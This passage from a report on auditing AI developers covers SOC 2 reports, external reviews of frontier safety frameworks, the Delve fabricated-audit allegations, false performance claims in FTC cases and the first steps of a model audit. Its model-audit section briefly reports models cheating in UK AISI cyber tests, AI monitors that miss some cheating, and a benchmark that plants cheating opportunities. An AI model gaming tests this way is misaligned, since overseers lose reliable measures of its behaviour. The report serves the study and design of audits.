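The sample size limits what the accountant can find. If 10% of all changes lacked their approvals, a random sample of 25 would still have about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of including none of them. That chance would be 28% if 5% of changes lacked approvals, and 60% if 2% did. A clean sample of 25 is therefore decent evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Rare failures can matter a great deal for an AI developer, because a single unapproved change could switch off a safety filter.

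A SOC 2 audit produces an opinion because the accountant judges the company's own description and choice of controls. Each company decides how to meet the criteria, so two companies with favourable reports may have quite different controls. The accountant can give four kinds of opinion: unqualified, qualified (favourable except for stated problems), adverse, or a disclaimer when there isn't enough evidence. A company can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report in all four cases. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate because the opinion covers a past date or period, and no certifying body makes surveillance visits or can withdraw a certificate.

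Readers should also check which controls the description leaves to other companies. The firm that hosts the telephone company's chatbot may exclude the model developer's controls from its report. It may also assume that the telephone company deletes the accounts of employees who leave. If the telephone company doesn't delete them, a former employee could still change the chatbot's price lists, even though the host's report is accurate.

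### Reviews against a developer's own safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a frontier developer keeps the promises in its safety framework, which neither a certificate nor a SOC 2 report can establish. The paper distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. It avoids the word "audit" because the standard is voluntary and audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance. This report still counts such a review as a governance audit if the reviewer is independent and compares evidence with criteria.

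The main practical problem is that companies don't write frameworks as lists of audit criteria. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, share each approved risk report "promptly" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A reviewer can judge case by case what counts as prompt, or turn the text into a control before starting, such as "within five working days, with a dated message as evidence". Homewood and colleagues also describe rating the maturity of whole processes, which shows progress better but doesn't give a plain yes-or-no answer.

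The reviewer's sources matter as much as the method. Organisation charts and published policies show how a company intends to govern itself, while internal reports and system documentation show how it has turned those intentions into procedures. Interviews give a view of what staff do, and access to monitoring systems and code lets the reviewer check directly. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

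Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, but also cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. Employees are more likely to disclose such problems when no manager is in the room.

Under the paper's options, "independent review" can mean very different things. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company is organised, at no fixed interval, and the public learns only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and subject experts review the company every 12 months. They use all four kinds of source, check a full set of controls and publish a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

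Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several commitments that such a reviewer could check. The right-hand column lists questions that a clean result would leave open.

| Commitment | Evidence to compare | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Publication dates | Is the reasoning in the reports sound? |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Distribution list, access log | Did the readers feel free to object? |
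| Update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance | Board minutes, log of staff reports | Did staff report what they knew? |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Date of the determination, date of publication | Should the company have reached that determination earlier? |

Typical findings are undramatic. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of lapses from its own review of its first year under the policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the tests that the policy specified without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. An outsider with access to the test records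 could have found all four lapses. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That change may well have been sensible, but a delay that broke the old rule could comply with the new one, so anyone comparing two years of reviews also has to compare the two versions of the policy.

### Commitments to external audit and what companies have published

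*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was external audit.

| Company | Score in December 2025 | What the framework committed the company to |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework, and outside advice on capabilities and safeguards |
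| Anthropic | 75% | Third-party reviews about once a year, of procedural compliance only |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside penetration tests and adversarial testing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% each | Possible use of outside experts, without a commitment to an independent audit |
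| Microsoft | 10% | A general remark on the value of learning from external review |

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies had documented a commitment, not how good it was, and they note that documented commitments may not match practice. G42's 90% is therefore a strong written promise, but it doesn't show that an auditor has visited. External audit is also one of the better-covered subjects. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the best overall score for any framework was 34%.

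Anthropic's "annual third-party review" checks whether the company carried out the steps in its policy, but not whether the results were right, a limit that is easy to overlook in the phrase. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this limit almost word for word, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The commitment doesn't mention publication, and no report of a procedural review appears to be public.

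The other frameworks may have changed since the scoring. Google, Meta and xAI, which each scored 10%, are now due to hire an external auditor under the White House accord, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. G42, Cohere and Microsoft haven't signed it. The accord doesn't specify the auditor's criteria, so the result won't necessarily be a compliance review.

Anthropic has also committed to outside review that goes beyond procedure and examines the reasoning in its risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its measures against them. This review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a model is highly capable and whether such information is missing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls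 "highly capable" a very high bar.

Several reviews of this kind are public, and one shows what a reviewer can find by asking for details. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, roughly whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The model's system card, Anthropic's public account of its tests, stated that five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic had contacted all five again, but METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of them had never answered the question directly. METR therefore found Anthropic's statement about the 16 employees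 inaccurate. The survey's most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. A review of procedural compliance would probably have missed this, because Anthropic had run its survey, written its report and had it approved.

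Parts of the August 2026 risk report received closer scrutiny. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also saw extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR received this broader access after Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

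METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state that they depended on redacted material. In the earlier reviews, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions in either the February review or the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. Outsiders now get conclusions that Anthropic has less power to block, from a reviewer with greater access, but they have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

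### What a governance audit reaches that a model test misses

The best argument for a governance audit is that some of the most important events at an AI developer leave traces only in its records. Staff may use a new model for weeks before its release, with access to code and other sensitive systems. Testing the released version comes too late to detect a problem in those weeks. Gomez and colleagues find that the external checks developers commission today largely don't cover the risks of such internal use. A governance auditor can ask who allowed the internal use, on what evidence and with what monitoring. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes its review before internal deployment and its monitoring of internal use, and an auditor can compare these descriptions with the logs.

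A model test can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether the executive who approved the release saw the result. A governance auditor can compare the date on the test report with the date on the approval. If the approval came first, the report can't have informed the decision.

The auditor compares the company's internal incident log with the incidents it reported. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that discovered one on 3 March and reported it on 25 March would be a week late. The auditor should also read the entries that staff classified as minor, because a company can avoid the deadline by classifying a critical incident as minor.

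A governance audit can reliably detect missing policies, unclear responsibility and skipped approvals. Auditors find missing policies by comparing the documents with the criteria. They find unclear responsibility when two managers disagree about who can stop a release, and skipped approvals when they trace events from system logs back to signatures.

A governance audit is comparatively cheap. Gomez and colleagues rate audits at each of their three levels on how quickly the findings lose value, how much the audit costs the organisation and how much it interferes with releases.

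| Level | Loss of value over time | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Low | High | Medium |

A governance audit mostly needs interviews, documents and established methods, whereas a model audit needs scarce specialists, secure access and repeated tests, and can directly delay a release. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly cycle suitable for governance audits, with extra reviews after an incident. Such reviews can provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and may overstate the difference in cost for developers that already pay for outside model tests, because much of the infrastructure already exists.

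The low rating for loss of value may be too low for frontier developers. Who holds the power to decide may change slowly, as Gomez and colleagues argue, but the rules those people apply can change within weeks. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, but the last version revised the threshold for automated research and reduced the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. An auditor whose period runs from July 2025 to June 2026 would have to apply five different versions, each to the events that occurred while it was in force.

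### How a sound process can approve a harmful system

Suppose the developer releases a model only if it answers at most 5% of 2,000 test questions falsely. A new version answers 3% falsely. The safety team checks the result, the head of safety signs off, the board receives its report and the developer releases the model. A governance auditor examines every step and finds no nonconformity. But the test questions cover general knowledge, and when customers ask the telephone company's chatbot how to cancel a contract, the model invents terms in 20% of its answers.

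A more thorough governance audit would not uncover the problem. Even if the auditor read every record instead of a sample and interviewed the whole staff, they would not find the 20% rate of false answers, because nobody at the developer has measured it. An alert auditor might notice that the test set contains no questions about contracts and question whether the developer chose its test well. That would be a useful finding about adequacy, but it is outside the scope of a review limited to procedural compliance, and it still wouldn't show how often the answers are false.

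A nonconformity can also have little to do with risk. Anthropic's evaluations were three days late, which broke its policy, but the delay is weak evidence of whether its models were dangerous. The number of nonconformities is therefore a poor measure of risk, whether it is high or low, and a buyer should read what each one concerns.

The auditor can prevent some misreadings by wording the conclusion narrowly. For example, the evidence may support "In the eight releases examined, the developer completed the approvals that its procedure requires" but not "The developer releases safe models." Even the narrow conclusion assumes that the approvals are genuine, the kind of assumption at issue in the case of the compliance company Delve.

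## How fabricated or misrepresented claims pass a governance audit

An assurance claim can be false even when every document behind it looks right. The documents may be forged, but a company can also mislead people with genuine records, sometimes without meaning to. This section separates five cases because an auditor has to look for each in a different place. In the examples, the developer of the telephone company's model chooses the documents and a governance auditor reads them.

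### Five kinds of false claim

The developer may forge records. Suppose staff skipped ten of the signed approvals that its release procedure requires, and someone writes and backdates them the week before the audit. The auditor compares each approval with the procedure, but the forger worked from the same procedure, so the forgeries contain every required field and nothing on the page shows when they were written.

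Genuine records can describe a control that doesn't work. Suppose a filter flags suspicious conversations and an employee reviews the flagged ones every Friday. A software update then breaks the filter, and it stops flagging anything. The employee keeps signing the weekly review, truthfully noting "no flagged conversations". The auditor finds 26 signed reviews for 26 weeks, just as there would be if the filter had worked and there had been no suspicious conversations, and concludes that the control operated.

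A true result can become a false claim when someone states it too broadly. For example, a developer's model might give false answers to 3% of 2,000 general-knowledge questions in English. The sales department then advertises it as "97% accurate", and a telephone company repeats the figure for a chatbot that discusses contracts in three languages. The auditor reads the test report, which is correct, but may not see the advertisement, because the audit criteria cover how the developer runs its tests but not how its salespeople describe them.

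The result may also come from another version of the model. For example, a developer might test a version in May, retrain it in June to make its tone friendlier, and release the June version under the same name. An auditor who looks for a test report under that name will find the May report. The auditor can detect the mismatch only by comparing exact version numbers, which both the report and the release record must include. Even then, it takes a deployment audit to check whether the live service runs the released version.

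An omitted bad result is probably the hardest misrepresentation to notice on paper. Suppose a model's true rate of false answers is 5.5%, just above the developer's limit of 5%. On a fresh set of 2,000 questions, it would still pass by chance about 18% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance of at least one pass is about 62%. The developer can then hand over the genuine passing report and leave out the other four.

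| False claim | Check that could expose it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forged record | Compare the record with a log or copy that the developer can't edit | A source outside the developer's control |
| Control that doesn't work | Give the control a case that it should catch, such as a planted conversation | Permission to test the running system |
| Result stated too broadly | Compare the wording of the claim with the questions, languages and users in the test | Advertising and sales material within the scope |
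| Result from another version | Match the version number in the test report with the one in the release record | Exact version numbers in both |
| Bad result left out | List all test runs from the computing logs and ask for the result of each | Access to the logs, not only to the reports |

A governance auditor can do most of these checks, but only by going beyond the documents the auditee compiled. METR, for example, found the error in Anthropic's account of its employee survey by corresponding with the company.

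### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. The 2026 allegations against it concern security compliance rather than AI safety audits, but auditors of AI companies rely on the same kinds of records, and many AI companies show customers the same kinds of reports.

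In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to the public. The following March, a former customer published an analysis of the leaked files under a pseudonym. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

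The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about security software from the section that is supposed to describe the individual company, and found it in 493. One shared sentence doesn't establish that the 493 reports were nearly identical throughout, but DeepDelver also gives other evidence of copying. A sentence with the same grammatical mistake appears in 492 reports, and the descriptions of customers' hosting on Amazon, Google or Microsoft differ only in the host's name.

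Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because no incidents had been reported, and all left out the same word in that sentence. They also all stated that there had been no significant changes to people or roles and that no customer had left.

The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through three months without a reportable incident, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. The absence of staff changes is harder to explain. Even if each company had a 95% chance of no significant change in that time, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about two in a million, assuming changes at different companies are independent. The identical typing error also suggests that nobody wrote these results for the company concerned.

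The most serious allegation is that some drafts contained the auditor's test procedures, results and favourable opinion before customers had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. Someone had typed "g" as the company's name in one row of the spreadsheet, apparently as a trial, and the resulting draft also included an independent auditor's report. Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

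According to DeepDelver, the platform also offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place and gave every company the same ten risks for its risk assessment. When DeepDelver's employer had forgotten to enrol some employees, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete. If these allegations are true, the records were forged. Other allegations concern overstatement. The employer's public security page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although the company had only run an automated scan. A subsidiary of a listed company stated that its report covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but according to DeepDelver the auditor tested only security.

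DeepDelver's employer negotiated the price of a SOC 2 report down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. That price should have been a warning, because even if both audits had cost nothing, it would have left $30 an hour for the penetration testers.

### Delve's denial and the state of the evidence

Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March 2026 it said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor, according to TechInformed. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Inc. also named three customers that were moving to rival platforms. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts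 a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Accorp, the audit firm named in most of the leaked reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

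Templates are a reasonable explanation for some of the evidence, since small software companies on the same platform may well use the same controls and describe them in the same words. They explain the auditors' results less well, because those are supposed to depend on what the auditor found at each company. Delve could reply that the leaked files were only drafts, which an auditor would still have to correct. DeepDelver compared a draft with the published report for two customers and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver asserts that the same is true of the other companies, but doesn't show it for each of them.

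DeepDelver is also anonymous, was a dissatisfied customer, and admits adopting policies that the employer knew were inaccurate, so the account of private conversations with Delve calls for caution. These concerns matter less for the leaked files, because DeepDelver published them and others can repeat the searches.

### Security incidents at Delve's customers

Soon after the post appeared, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their software to language models. LiteLLM was a Delve customer and advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to the compliance news site ComplianceHub.Wiki. One of the companies affected was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers and was not a Delve customer. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works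 with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a major breach.

In April, the web hosting company Vercel announced that hackers had entered its internal systems and accessed some customer data. They got in through a Context AI app that an employee had connected to Vercel's Google account. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* identifies Context AI as the second Delve customer involved in such an incident.

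These incidents don't show that false compliance reports led to the attacks. Delve had hundreds of customers, and some would probably have had security incidents in any year, whoever audited them. LiteLLM also had a second incident after leaving Delve became its stated plan. After the March attack, it said it was leaving Delve and would get certified again, but on 21 October its release process published another malicious version. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Contained*, report that this version stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledge that the security improvements LiteLLM made after March did not prevent the October incident. To find out whether weak audits contributed to the first attack, an investigator would have to identify the control that failed and ask whether a competent auditor would have tested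 it.

### The accounting profession's response and the lawsuits

The AICPA has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which accountants from outside the firm examine a selection of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance issued to these reviewers in May 2026. If a firm doesn't design its SOC 2 engagements around each client's risks, so that reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical across clients, the work is "nonconforming", meaning that it doesn't meet professional standards in all material respects.

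According to the guidance, reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, for example, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier reports. This is a sensible way to catch the copying that DeepDelver describes, because a copied report can look normal until it is read beside another client's. AICPA staff planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of such reviews early and help them select engagements.

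Peer review gives buyers limited protection. It takes place after the firm has issued its reports, when customers may have relied on them for months. It also covers accounting firms but not the bodies that issue ISO certificates, which accreditation bodies supervise. Proposals to change who oversees AI auditors go further than either peer review or accreditation.

An amended complaint filed in US federal court in the Northern District of Texas on 5 April 2026 names Delve as a defendant, together with Mercor and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the plaintiffs allege at least 494 fabricated compliance reports, on which LiteLLM's certifications and its users' trust partly rested. The leak also contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and Business Insider reports that the complaint refers to a "whistleblower", so the lawsuit probably doesn't independently confirm DeepDelver's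 account. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve as an implicit admission that its certifications were inadequate. That argument is weak, since a company might leave a supplier with a damaged reputation even if the supplier's work was sound. ComplianceHub.Wiki noted in April that the allegations were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable.

The case could matter for companies that had no part in any falsification. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies may face the liability if certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed. A buyer who files a supplier's certificate without reading the report behind it therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

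### The chance of finding a forged record

Suppose an auditor receives 200 approval records, of which 10 are forgeries, and picks 25 at random. The chance that all 25 are genuine is the number of ways to choose 25 records from the 190 genuine ones divided by the number of ways to choose 25 from all 200, or about 25%. The sample therefore contains at least one forgery about 75% of the time.

An auditor who samples a forgery still has to recognise it. Suppose a careful reader recognises one forgery in ten, from a wrong date or an odd signature. The sample contains 1.25 forgeries on average, so the chance that the auditor recognises at least one falls to about 12%.

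| What the auditor does | Chance of catching the fraud |
|---|---|
| Reads 25 records | 12% |
| Reads all 200 records | 65% |
| Checks 25 records against an independent source | 75% |
| Checks 51 records against an independent source | 95% |

An auditor who reads every record has a 10% chance of recognising each of the ten forgeries, so the probability of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The last two rows are based on the assumption that an independent source always exposes a forgery. If it does, checking 25 records against independent sources is more likely to uncover a forgery than reading eight times as many.

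The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the comparison depends on it. An auditor who could recognise more than about 13% of forgeries would be more likely to catch the fraud by reading all 200 records than by checking 25 at the source. But the calculation also treats each forgery as a separate chance of discovery, which favours reading the records. If one person made all ten from the same template, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the others. In the extreme case where the auditor recognises either all of them or none, reading all 200 records catches the fraud only 10% of the time, while checking 25 against an independent source still catches it 75% of the time.

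The auditor has to get the evidence directly from a source independent of the developer. For a background check, the auditor could ask the company that carried it out. For a release approval, the auditor could get the log from the firm that hosts the developer's software, since a screenshot from the developer would still be evidence supplied by the auditee.

Outside confirmation can also mislead. US prosecutors have charged executives of iLearning, an AI company, over false statements about its revenue and customers, including in documents given to its auditors. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the indictment describes money passing from iLearning to purported customers and back. The case concerns a financial audit, and the charges are unproven. If money did move this way, a bank could truthfully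 have confirmed each payment, so the auditor would also have had to find out who the customers were and what they had bought.

### How a company's certificate becomes a claim about a product

A certificate can mislead even if no one falsifies anything. Suppose the developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the Dublin office, and its sales team shortens the certificate's scope to "ISO 42001-certified AI" in a presentation. The telephone company, which has seen only the presentation, then writes on its website that customers can rely on "a certified safe assistant". The certifier didn't test the model and may never have heard of the chatbot.

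ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers, requires them to forbid clients from putting the certifier's mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A statement on packaging may say that the maker has a certified management system, but it has to name the maker, the standard and the certifier. On surveillance visits, the auditor is supposed to check how the client refers to its certification, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate for misuse.

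These rules work best against the developer, which has a contract with the certifier. The telephone company has no such contract, so the certifier has nothing to withdraw from it. If the certifier finds out about the claim on the telephone company's website, it can ask the developer to correct its customers, but a competitor, a journalist or a consumer protection authority is more likely to notice the claim than the certifier is.

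LiteLLM shows why the distinction matters even for a genuine certificate. According to TechInformed, its enterprise page described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". A user could easily have read this as describing the library, but could not have learned from either document whether the version published that morning contained malware.

The telephone company could more accurately say, "The developer of the model behind this assistant has a certified AI management system. The certification does not cover the assistant's answers." Marketing departments are unlikely to want the second sentence, but without it most customers will probably assume that the certification covers the answers.

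### Performance claims that a process audit would not have tested

Enforcement cases give a better idea of how false performance claims come to light. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. Workado had also claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing.

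A governance auditor at Workado could have checked that the company had a testing procedure, a test record and a manager's approval of the advertised figure. An auditor who compared the test material with the advertisement might have questioned the figure. Only someone who ran the detector on ordinary text could have found the 53%. Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order prohibits the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. An auditor can use that standard to check advertisements, although the order doesn't require an audit.

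In an earlier case, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for medical staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that the AI made up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement imposed no fine.

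An auditor could have questioned the Pieces figure with a short calculation. To be 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 summaries, a tester needs about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no such errors. Someone qualified would have to check each summary against the patient's records, or use a screening method with a known rate of missed errors. A governance auditor could at least have asked how many summaries the company had checked and what it counted as "severe". The answers could have shown that the evidence was too weak to support the figure, but not what the true rate was.

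Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to measure or substantiate the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. The second option is a good model for anyone commissioning an audit, because it ties the audit to the advertised claim rather than the company's general practices.

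Sometimes a company's records are better than testing for detecting a false claim. Nate, a shopping app, told investors that it used AI to complete purchases. According to Holland & Knight (2025), US authorities allege that contract workers abroad processed the transactions manually, while the founder raised more than $42 million. A tester who ordered shoes through the app would have received them and could have concluded that the technology worked. An auditor who read the overseas workers' contracts, or asked what the workers did, would have had a better chance of uncovering the truth, because the false claim was about how the app completed purchases.

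The FTC has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as it confirmed in October 2026, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An investigation does not establish that either company misled anyone, but a developer under investigation may have to show a regulator the internal documents behind its public statements on safety, including results it never gave an auditor.

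### Whether the auditor or the layer is to blame

Auditors can object that the rules already cover most of this. DeepDelver quotes an AICPA standard that requires "designing the examination to detect both intentional and unintentional material noncompliance". That standard applies to engagements that test compliance with specific requirements, but the standards for SOC 2 examinations also require professional scepticism and independence. On this view, an auditor who signs a prewritten conclusion has not carried out a governance audit, so the Delve allegations are not evidence against governance audits. The AICPA's Carl Mayes argues similarly in the *Journal of Accountancy* article, criticising firms that rely too heavily on compliance platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require.

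The objection is largely right about forgeries, missing results and results from the wrong version. Records that could expose all three often exist, and a competent auditor knows where to ask for them. If DeepDelver's account is true, the auditors signed reports on companies they had barely examined, which better auditors would not have done, and any reader who compared two of the reports could have noticed the problem.

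It is less convincing about controls that don't work. A sceptical auditor might wonder why a filter has flagged nothing for half a year, but the signed reviews are genuine and no further document will show whether the filter works. The auditor has to run a suspicious conversation through it and see whether it gets flagged. A governance audit can include such a test, and a SOC 2 auditor may re-perform some controls, but even an honest and experienced auditor can't do this in an audit limited to documents and interviews.

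Whether an audit detects a false performance claim depends more on which layer it examines than on who conducts it. Even a more suspicious auditor would not have found the 53% accuracy of Workado's detector in the company's files. It would be unfair to blame the auditor if the commissioner ordered an audit of the organisation and then used the result to advertise the product.

Standards also don't give the auditor more time. The auditee usually pays, and it can choose a cheaper firm that asks for less. Checking 51 approvals with an outside host takes much longer than reading 25 of them, but a customer who sees only the final certificate can't tell which the auditor did. An auditor who does the extra work may lose business to one who doesn't. Whoever commissions the audit can reduce this pressure by writing the checks into the contract, including how many records the auditor must confirm at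 the source, and by asking for that number in the final report.

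## Conducting a model audit

A model auditor runs the model and measures what it does, instead of reading about the developer's tests. Much of the difficulty lies in decisions that the final score doesn't show, such as which questions to ask and what counts as a wrong answer. This section uses the model behind the telephone company's chatbot as its example, but the steps are the same for more dangerous properties, such as the ability to break into computer systems.

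### From a property to a reported score

The auditor starts by turning the claim into a property that a test could contradict. "The model is truthful" is too vague. "The model gives false answers to at most 5% of customers' questions about telephone contracts, in English and without internet access" specifies the task, the language, the conditions and the limit. The auditor also has to decide beforehand how to score borderline answers such as "I don't know", because if they count as correct, a model that declines every question passes.

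Next the auditor needs test questions. A public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, costs little to use and lets readers compare models, but it probably won't cover telephone contracts, and its questions may have been in the model's training data. The auditor can instead draw questions at random from real customer enquiries and ask contract specialists to write the correct answers. Two specialists should answer some of the same questions independently. If they disagree on 8% of them, the test can't reliably show whether the model's error rate is below 5%.

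The auditor then fixes and records the exact model version, the instructions that precede each question, the tools, the amount of reasoning allowed, the number of attempts and the randomness setting. The auditor does the same for safeguards such as the developer's filters, because a test with them off measures what the model can do rather than what a user can get out of it when they are on.

The auditor's claim determines how hard they should try to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. To support the claim "this model cannot help with a cyberattack", the auditor has to give the model good tools, careful instructions and many attempts, because an attacker would do the same. To measure how often the model gives false answers, the auditor needs to observe its ordinary behaviour, because optimising the instructions would underestimate how often customers get false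 answers.

A program can score multiple-choice answers. Free text needs human markers or a second AI model as judge, and the auditor has to check that judge against human marks. If the judge misses half of the false answers, a measured rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of 6%, which is over the limit. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, analysed how often models cheated in its cyber tests, using an AI monitor to review each model's reasoning and actions. It estimated from manually identified examples how much the monitor missed, and reported its cheating rates as lower bounds. Auditors can also build the check into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks, so that a program can record each time a model takes one.

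The score also needs a margin of error. If the model answers 60 of 2,000 randomly drawn questions falsely, the rate is 3% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%, entirely below the 5% limit. Six false answers to 200 questions also give a rate of 3%, but the interval then runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the auditor can't conclude that the model meets the limit. Asking the same questions in different wordings doesn't help much. If an auditor asks 200 questions in ten wordings each, and the model gets all ten wordings of a question right or wrong together, the 2,000 answers contain no more information than 200. Many published tests don't account for this uncertainty. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

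Finally, the report should list what the auditor didn't test. For the telephone company, that could include other languages, long conversations, angry customers and questions about contracts signed before 2020. The report should also list runs that crashed and any earlier versions the auditor tried, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the published result was the only one.

### Benchmarks, capability evaluations, red-teaming and simulated tasks

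Auditors and evaluators use several kinds of test, and a good result means something different in each.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
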